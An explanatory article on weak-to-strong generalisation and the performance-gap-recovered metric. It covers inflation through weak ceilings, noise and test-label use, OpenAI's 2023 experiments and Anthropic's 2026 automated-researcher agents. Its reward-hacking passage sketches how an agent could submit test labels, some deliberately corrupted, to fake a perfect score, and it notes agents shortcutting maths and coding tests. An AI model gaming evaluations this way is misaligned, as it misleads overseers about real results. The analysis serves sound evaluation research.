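# Weak-to-strong generalisation and how its gap-recovered score can be inflated

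## What weak-to-strong experiments measure and how the score is computed

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when an AI model trains on the answers of a less able model and ends up better at the task than that model. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, study it as a small-scale version of the problem of how people can supervise systems more able than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, set out the experiment and defined a score for it, performance gap recovered (PGR), which later papers also used.

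In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI assistants, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No rater could reliably judge whether the code follows the user's instructions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Some ratings would be wrong, and a model trained on them may learn to reproduce the mistakes.

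Burns and colleagues are also hopeful, because a model that can write such a program should have some internal knowledge of whether the program does what the user asked. If so, its supervisors only need elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge or ability it already has. Flawed labels might be enough for that.

Researchers can't test this idea directly on questions that humans can't check, because they would have no correct answers to grade against. Burns and colleagues therefore used a task with known answers, with a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the superhuman system.

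### The three training runs

The experiment needs a set of examples with correct labels, which researchers usually split in half. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, for instance, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) drew up to 20,000 examples for each task and split them evenly. They fine-tuned a small model on the first half, using the correct labels. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of general data.) The resulting model, called the weak supervisor, then labels the second half. Its labels contain the mistakes it would ordinarily make on new examples. It would make fewer mistakes on the first half because it has already trained on those answers.

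In the second run, the researchers fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, on the weak supervisor's labels. These labels are often probabilities. If the supervisor gives a statement a probability *q* of being true and the student gives it *p*, the usual training loss is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The loss therefore rewards the student for copying the supervisor, including its errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained this way should imitate its supervisor perfectly and do no better. Real students train briefly on limited data, and may learn the correct pattern more easily than the supervisor's particular mistakes.

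In the third run, researchers fine-tune the same larger model on correct labels for comparison. Its score is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues say should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows" about the task. Papers differ in which correct labels they use. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) used correct solutions to the same half of the questions that the student had seen. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a mostly theoretical paper, defined the ceiling using a model also trained on the supervisor's half. More correct data will usually raise the ceiling, so two papers can use the same models and the same student and still measure the student against different ceilings.

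### The formula

With the three scores in hand, PGR is a single division:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the strong student 70% and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1. Many papers report PGR as a percentage.

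Two of the three scores in the formula come from models other than the student, so PGR can change even when the student doesn't. The table first shows how PGR changes when one score at a time differs from the starting case, then when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is only five points.

| Case | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 70% | 80% | 0.50 |
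| Lower ceiling | 60% | 70% | 76% | 0.625 |
| Higher ceiling | 60% | 70% | 84% | 0.42 |
| Higher weak score | 64% | 70% | 80% | 0.375 |
| Five-point gap | 67% | 70% | 72% | 0.60 |
| Five-point gap, student one point better | 67% | 71% | 72% | 0.80 |

A poor learning rate, too little training or an unlucky random seed can lower the ceiling from 80% to 76%. A team that spends weeks tuning its student but trains the ceiling model only once, with default settings, will tend to unintentionally report a PGR that is too high.

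The formula gives the size of these effects. Let *G* be the gap between the ceiling and the weak score. A small rise of *d* in the student's score raises PGR by *d*/*G*. The same rise in the ceiling lowers PGR by about PGR × *d*/*G*, and the same rise in the weak score lowers it by about (1 − PGR) × *d*/*G*. When PGR is close to 1, an error in the ceiling therefore changes it almost as much as an equal error in the student's score, while an equal error in the weak score barely changes it. This makes the ceiling the first thing to check when PGR is very high.

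Lang and colleagues' results show that students with nearly the same PGR can differ widely in accuracy. They trained Alibaba's language model Qwen-14B on SciQ, a set of science questions, where its ceiling was 93.4%. With GPT-2, a much older and smaller OpenAI model, as supervisor, the weak score was 64.7% and plain fine-tuning brought the student to 77.9%, a PGR of 0.46. With the 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen as supervisor, the weak score was 83.8% and the student reached 88.1%, a PGR of 0.45. The student supervised by GPT-2 was about ten points less accurate than the other student, and also less accurate than the smaller Qwen model that supervised it.

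PGR also magnifies small differences in accuracy. With the smaller Qwen as supervisor, six standard training methods all scored between 88.1% and 89.6% on SciQ. Their PGRs ranged from 0.45 to 0.60, which makes a difference of 1.5 percentage points in accuracy look like a ranking of the methods. The method with the highest PGR came last of the six when GPT-2 was the supervisor.

### Sampling error and small gaps

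Every accuracy in the formula is an estimate from a limited number of test questions. For accuracy *a* on *n* questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) is the square root of *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*. At 70% on 1,000 questions, it is about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors in the three scores were independent, the starting case above would have a PGR of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.09. If the gap were only five points, with the student still halfway, the standard error would be about 0.35, and a measured PGR of 0.5 would be consistent with almost any true value between 0 and 1.

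That calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because researchers normally test all three models on the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all three scores rise together, and any shift common to all three cancels out of the formula. But the calculation also leaves out training noise. A second run with a different random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and other chance elements of training, gives a slightly different model, so anyone who keeps the best of several runs is partly selecting for luck.

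When the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is small enough, the denominator of PGR may be mostly noise. The ratio then has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with reward models, which score chatbot answers so that the better of two gets the higher number. On the Anthropic Helpful dataset, the weak supervisor ranked 71.05% of pairs correctly and the ceiling 71.31%. One student reached 72.77%, a gain of 1.72 points over a gap of 0.26, for a PGR of 661.5%. The weak score and the ceiling each varied between random seeds by more than twice the 0.26-point gap.

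On another of their datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, the same training method had a PGR of 1,537.5%. The published gains imply that the gap, which is the denominator of the score, was about 0.08 points. The test has 1,222 pairs, each worth about 0.08 points, so the gap was about one test pair.

Values outside the range from 0 to 1 can still be meaningful. When the ceiling clearly outperforms the supervisor, a negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, on solutions to competition mathematics problems written by the much smaller Gemma 2B. The supervisor solved 11.6% of the 500 test problems and the student 10.0%, a difference of eight problems. The ceiling solved 31 more problems than the supervisor, so PGR was −8/31, or −25.81%. This is some evidence that plain fine-tuning failed on this task, though eight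 problems out of 500 is a small difference.

A PGR above 1 means that the student beat the ceiling. Yang and colleagues observed this on the two hardest levels of the same mathematics test after adding a second stage of training, in which the student learned to prefer its own most frequent answers to the supervisor's conflicting ones. The term "ceiling" is misleading here, because training on correct labels is only one way to draw out a model's abilities, and another may draw out more.

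PGR is meaningless when the weak supervisor outscores the ceiling. There is no gap to recover, and the negative denominator reverses the scale, so better students get lower scores. This happened when Le and colleagues trained Qwen models on one preference dataset, HelpSteer3, and tested them on Anthropic Helpful, where the weak supervisor reached 59.43% and the ceiling 58.40%. They did not report PGR for this test. Their best student, at 67.63%, was more than eight points better than its supervisor but would get −8.0, while their worst, at 56.82%, would get +2.5. PGR should be left blank in such cases.

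### Averages, raw accuracy and a different baseline

One of several ways around these problems is to average the underlying scores over many tasks before dividing. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used a loose adaptation of PGR for a related experiment. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They then tried to read the correct answer from the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. Instead of accuracy, they used AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random true statement above a random false one. The low mark was the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's contexts, and the high mark was the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts.

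On a set of questions about book authors, the weak floor and the strong ceiling were both 0.64 after rounding. Because PGR divides by the gap between them, its values for that dataset run from −23.80 to 5.38, while on most of the others nearly all values lie between 0 and 1. Mallen and colleagues therefore averaged the AUROC values first and calculated PGR from the averages.

The order of these steps can change which method scores highest. Their best probe had a PGR of 0.75 when they averaged before computing PGR, and the other methods had 0.72 or less. The plain mean of its PGRs on the 11 datasets is only 0.27, because two datasets with small gaps lower it. A simpler probe scored 0.69 by their procedure but has a plain mean of 0.88, and most of its advantage comes from an outlying PGR of 5.38 on the "authors" dataset.

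Averaging performance across datasets before computing PGR weights each dataset's PGR by the size of its gap, so datasets where the supervisor and ceiling perform almost equally hardly count. This reduces noise, but a few tasks with wide gaps can determine the result. Burns and colleagues instead took the median PGR across their language tasks, which also limits the effect of a single extreme value.

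Another way is to report plain accuracy. Yang and colleagues computed PGR but put it in an appendix, remarking that its variations across weak models "do not provide meaningful insights". Their figures support this. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student supervised by Llama 2 7B scored 63.76% against a weak score of 33.81%, a PGR of 0.79. The student with the better supervisor, Mistral 7B, solved more problems, scoring 68.39% against a weak score of 59.51%, but its PGR was lower, at 0.71.

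Le and colleagues kept PGR for comparison with earlier work and added three measures in plain points of accuracy:

- Raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the weak supervisor's on data like the training data.
- Absolute OOD gain is the same difference on a dataset that neither model trained on.
- The net transfer score is the absolute OOD gain less any points by which the student fell below its supervisor on the original data.

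One of their students gained 9.95 points on an unfamiliar dataset while losing 15.67 on the familiar one, for a net score of −5.72. None of these measures has a denominator, so none can become arbitrarily large. But they don't show how much improvement was possible. A two-point gain closes most of a three-point gap but very little of a thirty-point one. Printing the three accuracies next to PGR, as Lang and colleagues do, takes no extra work and shows readers how large the gap was.

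Dong and colleagues ask a more practical question. Somebody had correct labels with which to train the weak supervisor, so why not train the strong model on those directly? Their outperforming ratio compares the two options:

outperforming ratio = error of the strong model trained on the few correct labels / error of the strong student

A ratio above 1 favours weak-to-strong training. Below 1, training the strong model directly on the small labelled set is more accurate and cheaper. The error used in the ratio is excess risk, the average squared distance between a model's predictions and the true values. In the starting case above, suppose the strong model reaches 74% accuracy when trained on the correct labels used to train the supervisor. With ordinary error rates in place of excess risk, the ratio is 26/30, or 0.87. The student's PGR is still 0.5, even though training the strong model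 directly on those labels gives a more accurate model.

This can happen even where the student clearly improves on its supervisor. In simulations, Dong and colleagues varied the overlap between the features the two models rely on. With little overlap, the supervisor's errors act like random noise, which the student can average out given enough examples, and the student could beat both its supervisor and the directly trained strong model. With a large overlap, the student copied more of the errors and still beat its supervisor, but did worse than the directly trained model. Even with little overlap, the directly trained model eventually did better than the student as the number of correct labels grew.

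The comparison is a fairer test than PGR of whether a method is useful today, but it matters less if the aim is to study a future in which no correct labels exist.

### Accuracy and latent ability

PGR measures only where the student's accuracy on one test lies between two other accuracies. It does not account for which questions the student got right or how it reached its answers. Researchers still take a high PGR as a sign that weak labels brought out ability the strong model already had.

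In Anthropic Helpful, the preferred answer is the longer of the two in 59% of pairs, by Le and colleagues' count. After training on HelpSteer3, their Llama weak supervisor scored 52.96% on this dataset and their Llama ceiling model scored 60.98%. If the test pairs resemble the dataset as a whole, a rule that always picks the longer answer, whether or not it is more helpful, would get a PGR of about 0.75. A student model that learned this rule from its training data would get the same score.

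Even when a student has learned the task properly, its score may overstate how well the method would work when humans supervise superhuman models. Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and that problem. First, large models learn from text that people wrote, so their training data already contains examples of human-level performance on ordinary tasks, which may make that performance easy to bring out. There would be no such examples of superhuman performance. Second, future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, so they may copy a human supervisor's errors more readily than today's students copy a small model's errors.

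One partial check is to test the student on an out-of-distribution (OOD) split, which is test data from a different source or difficulty range than the training data. A habit that works only because of a quirk in the training set should fail there, unless the test data share that quirk. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that the student did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of image corruption in ImageNet-C, a benchmark of deliberately degraded photographs, which makes PGR negative. In Le and colleagues' experiments, the student with a PGR of 1,537.5% fell 0.39 points below its supervisor when they tested it on another dataset about harmless answers.

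### Evaluators and submissions

PGR also depends on how researchers use the correct test labels. The evaluator is the program or server that holds those labels and returns a score. A submission is one set of predictions, or one trained model, that a researcher sends to it. Each score reveals a little information about the hidden labels. If the researcher drops the methods that scored badly and refines the ones that scored well, that information influences the final method, even though no test label appeared in the training data. Gains that come from using earlier scores to choose later attempts on the same test are called adaptive overfitting.

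The remedy is a held-out evaluator, a test whose results guided no choice of method, setting or model. Burns and colleagues scored their students against correct labels many times while developing their methods, but kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of that process. Whether a test is held-out depends on how researchers have used it, so even an out-of-distribution dataset, which contains unfamiliar data, stops being held-out once someone uses its scores to choose a method, setting or model.

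Reward hacking goes further than overfitting and covers any way of raising a measured score that defeats the purpose of the measurement. The risk is greater with an automated researcher, an AI agent that proposes methods, runs experiments and submits results without step-by-step human direction. Such an agent can make a great many submissions with a single number as its goal. In the starting case, an agent that obtained the test labels and submitted them as its predictions would get 100% accuracy and a PGR of 2.0, which should raise suspicion. If it first changed a fifth of the labels to wrong answers, it would get 80% accuracy and a PGR of exactly 1.

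## The 2023 OpenAI experiments

Burns and colleagues, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, published their experiments in December 2023. Superalignment is the company's term for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Their largest student was GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They also released code so that others could run similar experiments, and OpenAI offered $10 million in research grants.

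### Models and tasks

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and training text. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were not among them, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the paper is a small member of the GPT-4 family with roughly GPT-2's ability.

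The first group of tasks was 22 public language datasets on ethics, common sense, logical inference, sentiment and other subjects. Burns and colleagues turned them all into yes-or-no questions. For example, they split each multiple-choice question into several items, each pairing the question with one possible answer, which was either right or wrong. They kept the numbers of "yes" and "no" items about equal, so guessing scored about 50%.

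The second task was solving chess puzzles from lichess.org. The model read the moves of a game up to the puzzle position and had to produce the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles, the student trained on another 50,000, and the test used another 5,000. The third task used the private data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. People had compared possible answers to the same request, and the model had to predict which answer they preferred.

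With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of sizes, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets (median) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs close in size | PGR fell |
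| ChatGPT preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

The preference task is the closest of the three to how companies align their models, and it had the worst results. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Burns and colleagues suggest that base models may not already represent which answer people would prefer. They tried to create this representation by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the human ratings. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even when measured against a ceiling model with the same extra training. However, some of the answers in those conversations came from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have helped the student.

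For chess, the OpenAI researchers used bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises an even larger one. With two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on preferences.

### How the confidence loss works

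The largest improvement came on the language tasks, from an addition to the training loss that Burns and colleagues call the auxiliary confidence loss. Besides rewarding the student for matching the weak labels, it rewards the student for standing by its own answers. For each batch of examples, training goes as follows:

1. The student gives every statement in the batch a probability of being true.
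2. The half of the statements with the highest probabilities get a 1 and the other half a 0. These are the student's "hardened" answers.
3. The training program mixes each hardened answer with the weak label: target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened answer.
4. The student trains towards this target with the usual loss.

The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

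Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while a large student gives it 80%, which is in the upper half of the student's predictions for the batch. At the start of training the target is 0.30, so training moves the student's estimate towards the supervisor's. When α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its own answer.

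Once α reaches 0.75, the target is at least 0.75 for every statement in the upper half and at most 0.25 for every statement in the lower half, whatever the weak label. The weak label for a statement then can't directly reverse the student's answer to it. That answer can change only through what the student learns from other examples. The weak labels therefore have the most influence early, when they can show the student what the task is, and less later, when the student might start to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

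Dividing each batch in half also gives the student information about the correct labels, because Burns and colleagues had balanced the datasets so that about half of the statements were true. They report that this made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but helped significantly in a few settings. They recommend estimating the proportion of true statements from the weak labels when the data are unbalanced.

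With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, an improvement of about 55 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives a higher starting point for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor, which typically recovered about half of the gap with plain fine-tuning and nearly 80% with the confidence loss, an improvement of about 30 points. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, and on some datasets it did not help.

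EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with open models. It used Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where the models did not already have near-perfect scores. The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21, but its average advantage could easily be due to chance (p = 0.135). EleutherAI estimated from OpenAI's graphs that the loss should do little for models of these sizes, so this result does not contradict the 80% figure. However, the replication supports the basic effect much better than it supports the confidence loss.

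### Correct labels during development

Burns and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they checked their methods against correct labels during development, holding out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. In the original version they wrote that they did so "many times", but they dropped those words from the conference version.

According to an appendix, the researchers tuned their methods' settings only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 language datasets. The appendix also lists about ten other ideas that gave little or no consistent benefit, including adding random noise to the labels, averaging the model's weights over training and limiting how much fine-tuning could change it. Picking one method out of a dozen by its scores on correct labels can easily lead to adaptive overfitting.

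The held-out model is good protection against this. The rise to nearly 80% is for GPT-4, the held-out model, as the student, so Burns and colleagues can't have chosen the confidence loss because it happened to suit GPT-4. The datasets offer less protection, because the median covers all 22, including the eight used for tuning. The main text plots eight datasets as a representative sample, and six of those were also used for tuning. An appendix plots all 22, which lets readers compare the tuning datasets with the rest, though it labels them with numbers instead of names.

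### Overfitting to the supervisor's mistakes

When student and supervisor were close in size, the student's accuracy usually rose throughout training. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before it had seen all the training data once. It fell because the student was learning general patterns in the supervisor's errors. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples after seeing them repeatedly.

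To measure how much this reduced accuracy, Burns and colleagues found the point in training when each student scored highest on the correct test labels. They compared the student's PGR at that point with its PGR under stopping rules that don't need correct labels. One such rule stops training when the student best matches the weak labels on a separate set of examples.

| Tasks and training method | Compared with | PGR gained by stopping at the best moment |
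|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT preferences, plain fine-tuning | End of training | About 5 points |
| Language, plain fine-tuning | End of training | 15 points |
| Language, plain fine-tuning | Stopping by weak labels | 10 points |
| Language with large size gaps, plain fine-tuning | Stopping by weak labels | 15 points |
| Language with large size gaps, confidence loss | Stopping by weak labels | About 5 points |

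The OpenAI researchers call using test labels to decide when to stop training "cheating" and do not count it as a valid method, because those labels are supposed to be unavailable. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 10 to 15 points, which shows how sensitive the score is to even limited use of test labels. These gains may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

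The students' answers also showed signs of copying. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. With plain fine-tuning, students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than that, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' mistakes. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong.

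Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they should have been better able to learn those mistakes. This is encouraging only if supervisors' mistakes are also hard for future models to learn.

### Prompting and pretraining leakage

Large models could do many of the language tasks without any weak labels. On seven of the datasets, Burns and colleagues tried zero-shot prompting, which gives the model only instructions, and five-shot prompting, which adds five examples with correct labels. Most models did poorly, but accuracy improved sharply with size. On many tasks, five-shot prompting of the largest models was competitive with fine-tuning them on the full set of correct labels. When the five examples had weak labels instead, the largest students still matched or beat plain weak-to-strong fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss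 generally did better than prompting.

In chess, training on labels from very weak supervisors made some students worse than the same model with a zero-shot prompt. PGR can't show this because its zero point is the supervisor's score, not the untrained student's. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 0.5 even if the student would have scored 75% without training. Zero-shot prompting is therefore a useful baseline, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues included it in their 2026 automated run, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

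The prompting results also support an objection to the high PGRs on language tasks. If a short prompt elicits most of GPT-4's ability, the weak labels may do little more than indicate which familiar task to perform. This alone is not a fault, because the method is meant to elicit existing ability. But GPT-4 may have learned these tasks from human text, which may offer no such help with superhuman tasks.

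Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. They think the training text very likely included questions similar to those in SciQ, the science dataset. They suspect that leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, so the prompting results may exaggerate the problem, but they had not tested this.

One of the experiments did not have this kind of leakage. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised students that were simple classifiers built on the internal features of DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of test images correctly. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%, and another reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. Leakage therefore can't be the whole explanation for weak-to-strong generalisation. But the experiment covers only image classification, so it can't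 show how much of GPT-4's 80% on language tasks came from leakage.

### Imitation saliency

Burns and colleagues' other concern, which they call imitation saliency, is that future models may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copies a small model's. To test an extreme case, they added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's answer and asked the student for its own opinion, so the student could copy its supervisor just by reading the prompt. Compared with the original tasks, average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss lost most of its benefit, though it still helped on several datasets.

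This is the most worrying result in the paper for anyone hoping to use the method with human supervisors. Human supervisors won't normally write their answers into the prompt, but a model that can predict those answers accurately would be in nearly the same position as one that is shown them.

Another experiment showed that the kind of mistake in the labels matters as well as the number. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal features for SciQ questions. The weak supervisors could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisors. The researchers then made equally accurate labels by flipping correct labels at random. The student did much better than these labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn and tend to cancel out.

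Results with random errors are therefore a poor guide to human supervision. People make systematic mistakes, such as consistently preferring answers that sound confident.

### Later findings on overfitting

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall in accuracy in simpler models that they can analyse mathematically. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with plentiful data, a student can beat its supervisor early in training. In the paper's experiments, the student's accuracy then often fell and settled at or below the supervisor's level. Not every case in the paper required early stopping, so the best time to stop depends on both the data and the models.

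Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried to remove the wrong labels instead. They had the weak model answer each maths question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. They trained the strong model on these and had it answer the discarded questions. They then added its most consistent answers to the training data and trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set.

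With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 supervising the 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, PGR rose from 7.19% to 120.50%, but accuracy rose only from 75.20% to 81.50%. The published figures imply a gap of about 5.6 points between supervisor and ceiling, so a 6.3-point gain in accuracy raised PGR by about 113 percentage points. Shi and colleagues also tried several thresholds for how consistent an answer had to be, and 120.50% seems to be the best test result among them. If so, part of the gain may come from choosing the threshold by its test score.

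Raising the filtering threshold made the remaining questions easier. In MATH, a set of competition problems, their average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Students eventually got worse, even though a larger share of their labels was correct. Burns and colleagues had also tried keeping only the labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were.

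These methods have not removed the need for better supervision. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes a way to learn which weak labels to trust, describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) summarises several explanations from theoretical papers. Students may correct wrong labels, handle cases that the supervisor could not, or benefit from representing the data differently.

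Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the last of these precise for simple linear students. Such a student copies the part of the supervisor's error that its own features can express and filters out the rest. In the basic case, its improvement over the supervisor is:

gain = squared error filtered out − squared error the student would have with correct labels

In one example, the supervisors in two situations have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in the first situation and 6 in the second, because in the second it can express more of the supervisor's error. This fits the SciQ experiment, in which labels of equal accuracy led to very different students. The proof does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model, because that is not linear.

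The features come from pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using two open models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, whose developers had saved copies throughout pretraining. They used 154 copies of Pythia and 317 of OLMo as students, with one-billion-parameter models as supervisors, on data about helpful and harmless answers. The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat the supervisor. Later copies did, and their scores eventually levelled off.

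Yao and colleagues also measured how well a linear probe on the model's internal features could pick out the better answer. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' scores. This is partly expected, because the students were also linear classifiers on the same frozen features. But the probe's accuracy also predicted success better than the model's general skill at predicting text, which suggests that weak labels work best when pretraining has made the relevant distinction easy to read from the model's features.

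Fine-tuning a strong model on weak labels can make the correct answers easier to extract with a linear probe, even where the model's own answers are still wrong. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe on the original strong model with correct labels, and it averaged 72% accuracy. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a probe trained with correct labels reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels.

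Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that something similar can happen in a small two-layer network. Their strong model initially encodes roughly where the feature for each task lies, but not its exact direction. Training on a weak specialist's outputs finds the direction and leaves features for other tasks largely intact, if training stops early enough. The theorem does not guarantee that this direction is more accurate than the supervisor's, so it is a better explanation of how weak labels can bring out a latent feature than of how a student outperforms its supervisor.

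Even with this theory, researchers still need correct labels. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, weak labels and trained students are identical, and only the unseen correct answers differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels reduces squared error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. Researchers could not tell the two situations apart with any amount of unlabelled data, but they could with a limited number of correct labels. EleutherAI's experimental results varied so much between datasets that it similarly concluded that people supervising a superhuman model would still need some check more reliable than their ordinary judgement.

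## The automated researchers that reached 0.97

In April 2026, Anthropic published a weak-to-strong study in which AI agents did most of the research. Nine agents running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to raise PGR and could check their attempts against correct labels an unlimited number of times. Within five days they reached a PGR of 0.97, while two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week. Wen and colleagues describe the study in detail, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announces it more briefly.

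Anthropic picked this problem because it has a single score that agents can work towards, which most alignment problems lack. It also hoped that any widely applicable methods the agents found could help train later agents on research tasks that are harder to grade.

### Models, data and the research loop

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, two open models with about half a billion and four billion parameters. Wen and colleagues chose them because the gap between their scores was substantial, the smaller model did better than guessing, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

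The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers is better. It resembles the ChatGPT preference task, on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results. The training examples and part of the test came from the preference datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The rest of the test, the OOD split, came from the reward-model benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The headline PGR covers both parts. Wen and colleagues also built maths and coding tests, but kept them out of this search because the agents had found ways to solve them without using the weak labels or the student's abilities.

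Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The researchers had removed the correct labels from it, for the training data as well as the test data. A typical cycle went as follows:

1. The agent proposes an idea, often after reading what the other agents have found.
2. It writes the code and trains the strong student, sometimes after a small, cheap experiment to see whether the idea is worth a full run.
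3. It runs the trained student on the test questions and submits the predictions to a remote server.
4. The server compares the predictions with the correct labels and returns a PGR.
5. The agent posts its findings to a shared forum, uploads its code and decides what to try next.

The agents could change this order and submit as many times as they wanted. They couldn't calculate PGR themselves, so every score came from the server. The agents used their test-set scores to choose between methods, so the test set was not a held-out evaluator, although Wen and colleagues call it held-out because the agents had no access to its labels.

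The run took 800 agent-hours, an average of 89 hours for each agent. It cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

### Different starting directions

The researchers compared two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent on one team its own starting direction and gave the other team none. One agent's prompt suggested interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and another's suggested reweighting the training data. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 454*, quotes the researchers describing these directions as "very ambiguous and short".

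The team with human directions improved faster and finished higher. Agents on the team without them soon settled on similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Even so, Anthropic reports that these agents reached almost triple the human baseline of 0.23, which would be a little under 0.69. The agents could therefore make more than half of the improvement from 0.23 to 0.97 without human directions.

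To measure how varied the ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort them into eleven families, such as data filtering, self-training and changes to the loss function. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current ideas:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of active agents working in a given family, and the sum runs over all the families. The entropy is 0 if all nine agents work in the same family and log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if each works in a different one. Entropy fell quickly in the team without assigned directions, but assigning directions largely prevented this.

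With only one team of each kind, the difference in final PGR may be partly luck. The agents on a team read one another's findings, so they aren't nine independent trials, and one good discovery could raise the whole team's score.

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found no such benefit. Its agents looked for ways to reduce problems such as deception and flattery in AI models. They started from a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. The human ideas were much more specific than the short hints in the April study, and all the agents began with a shared survey of earlier research, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

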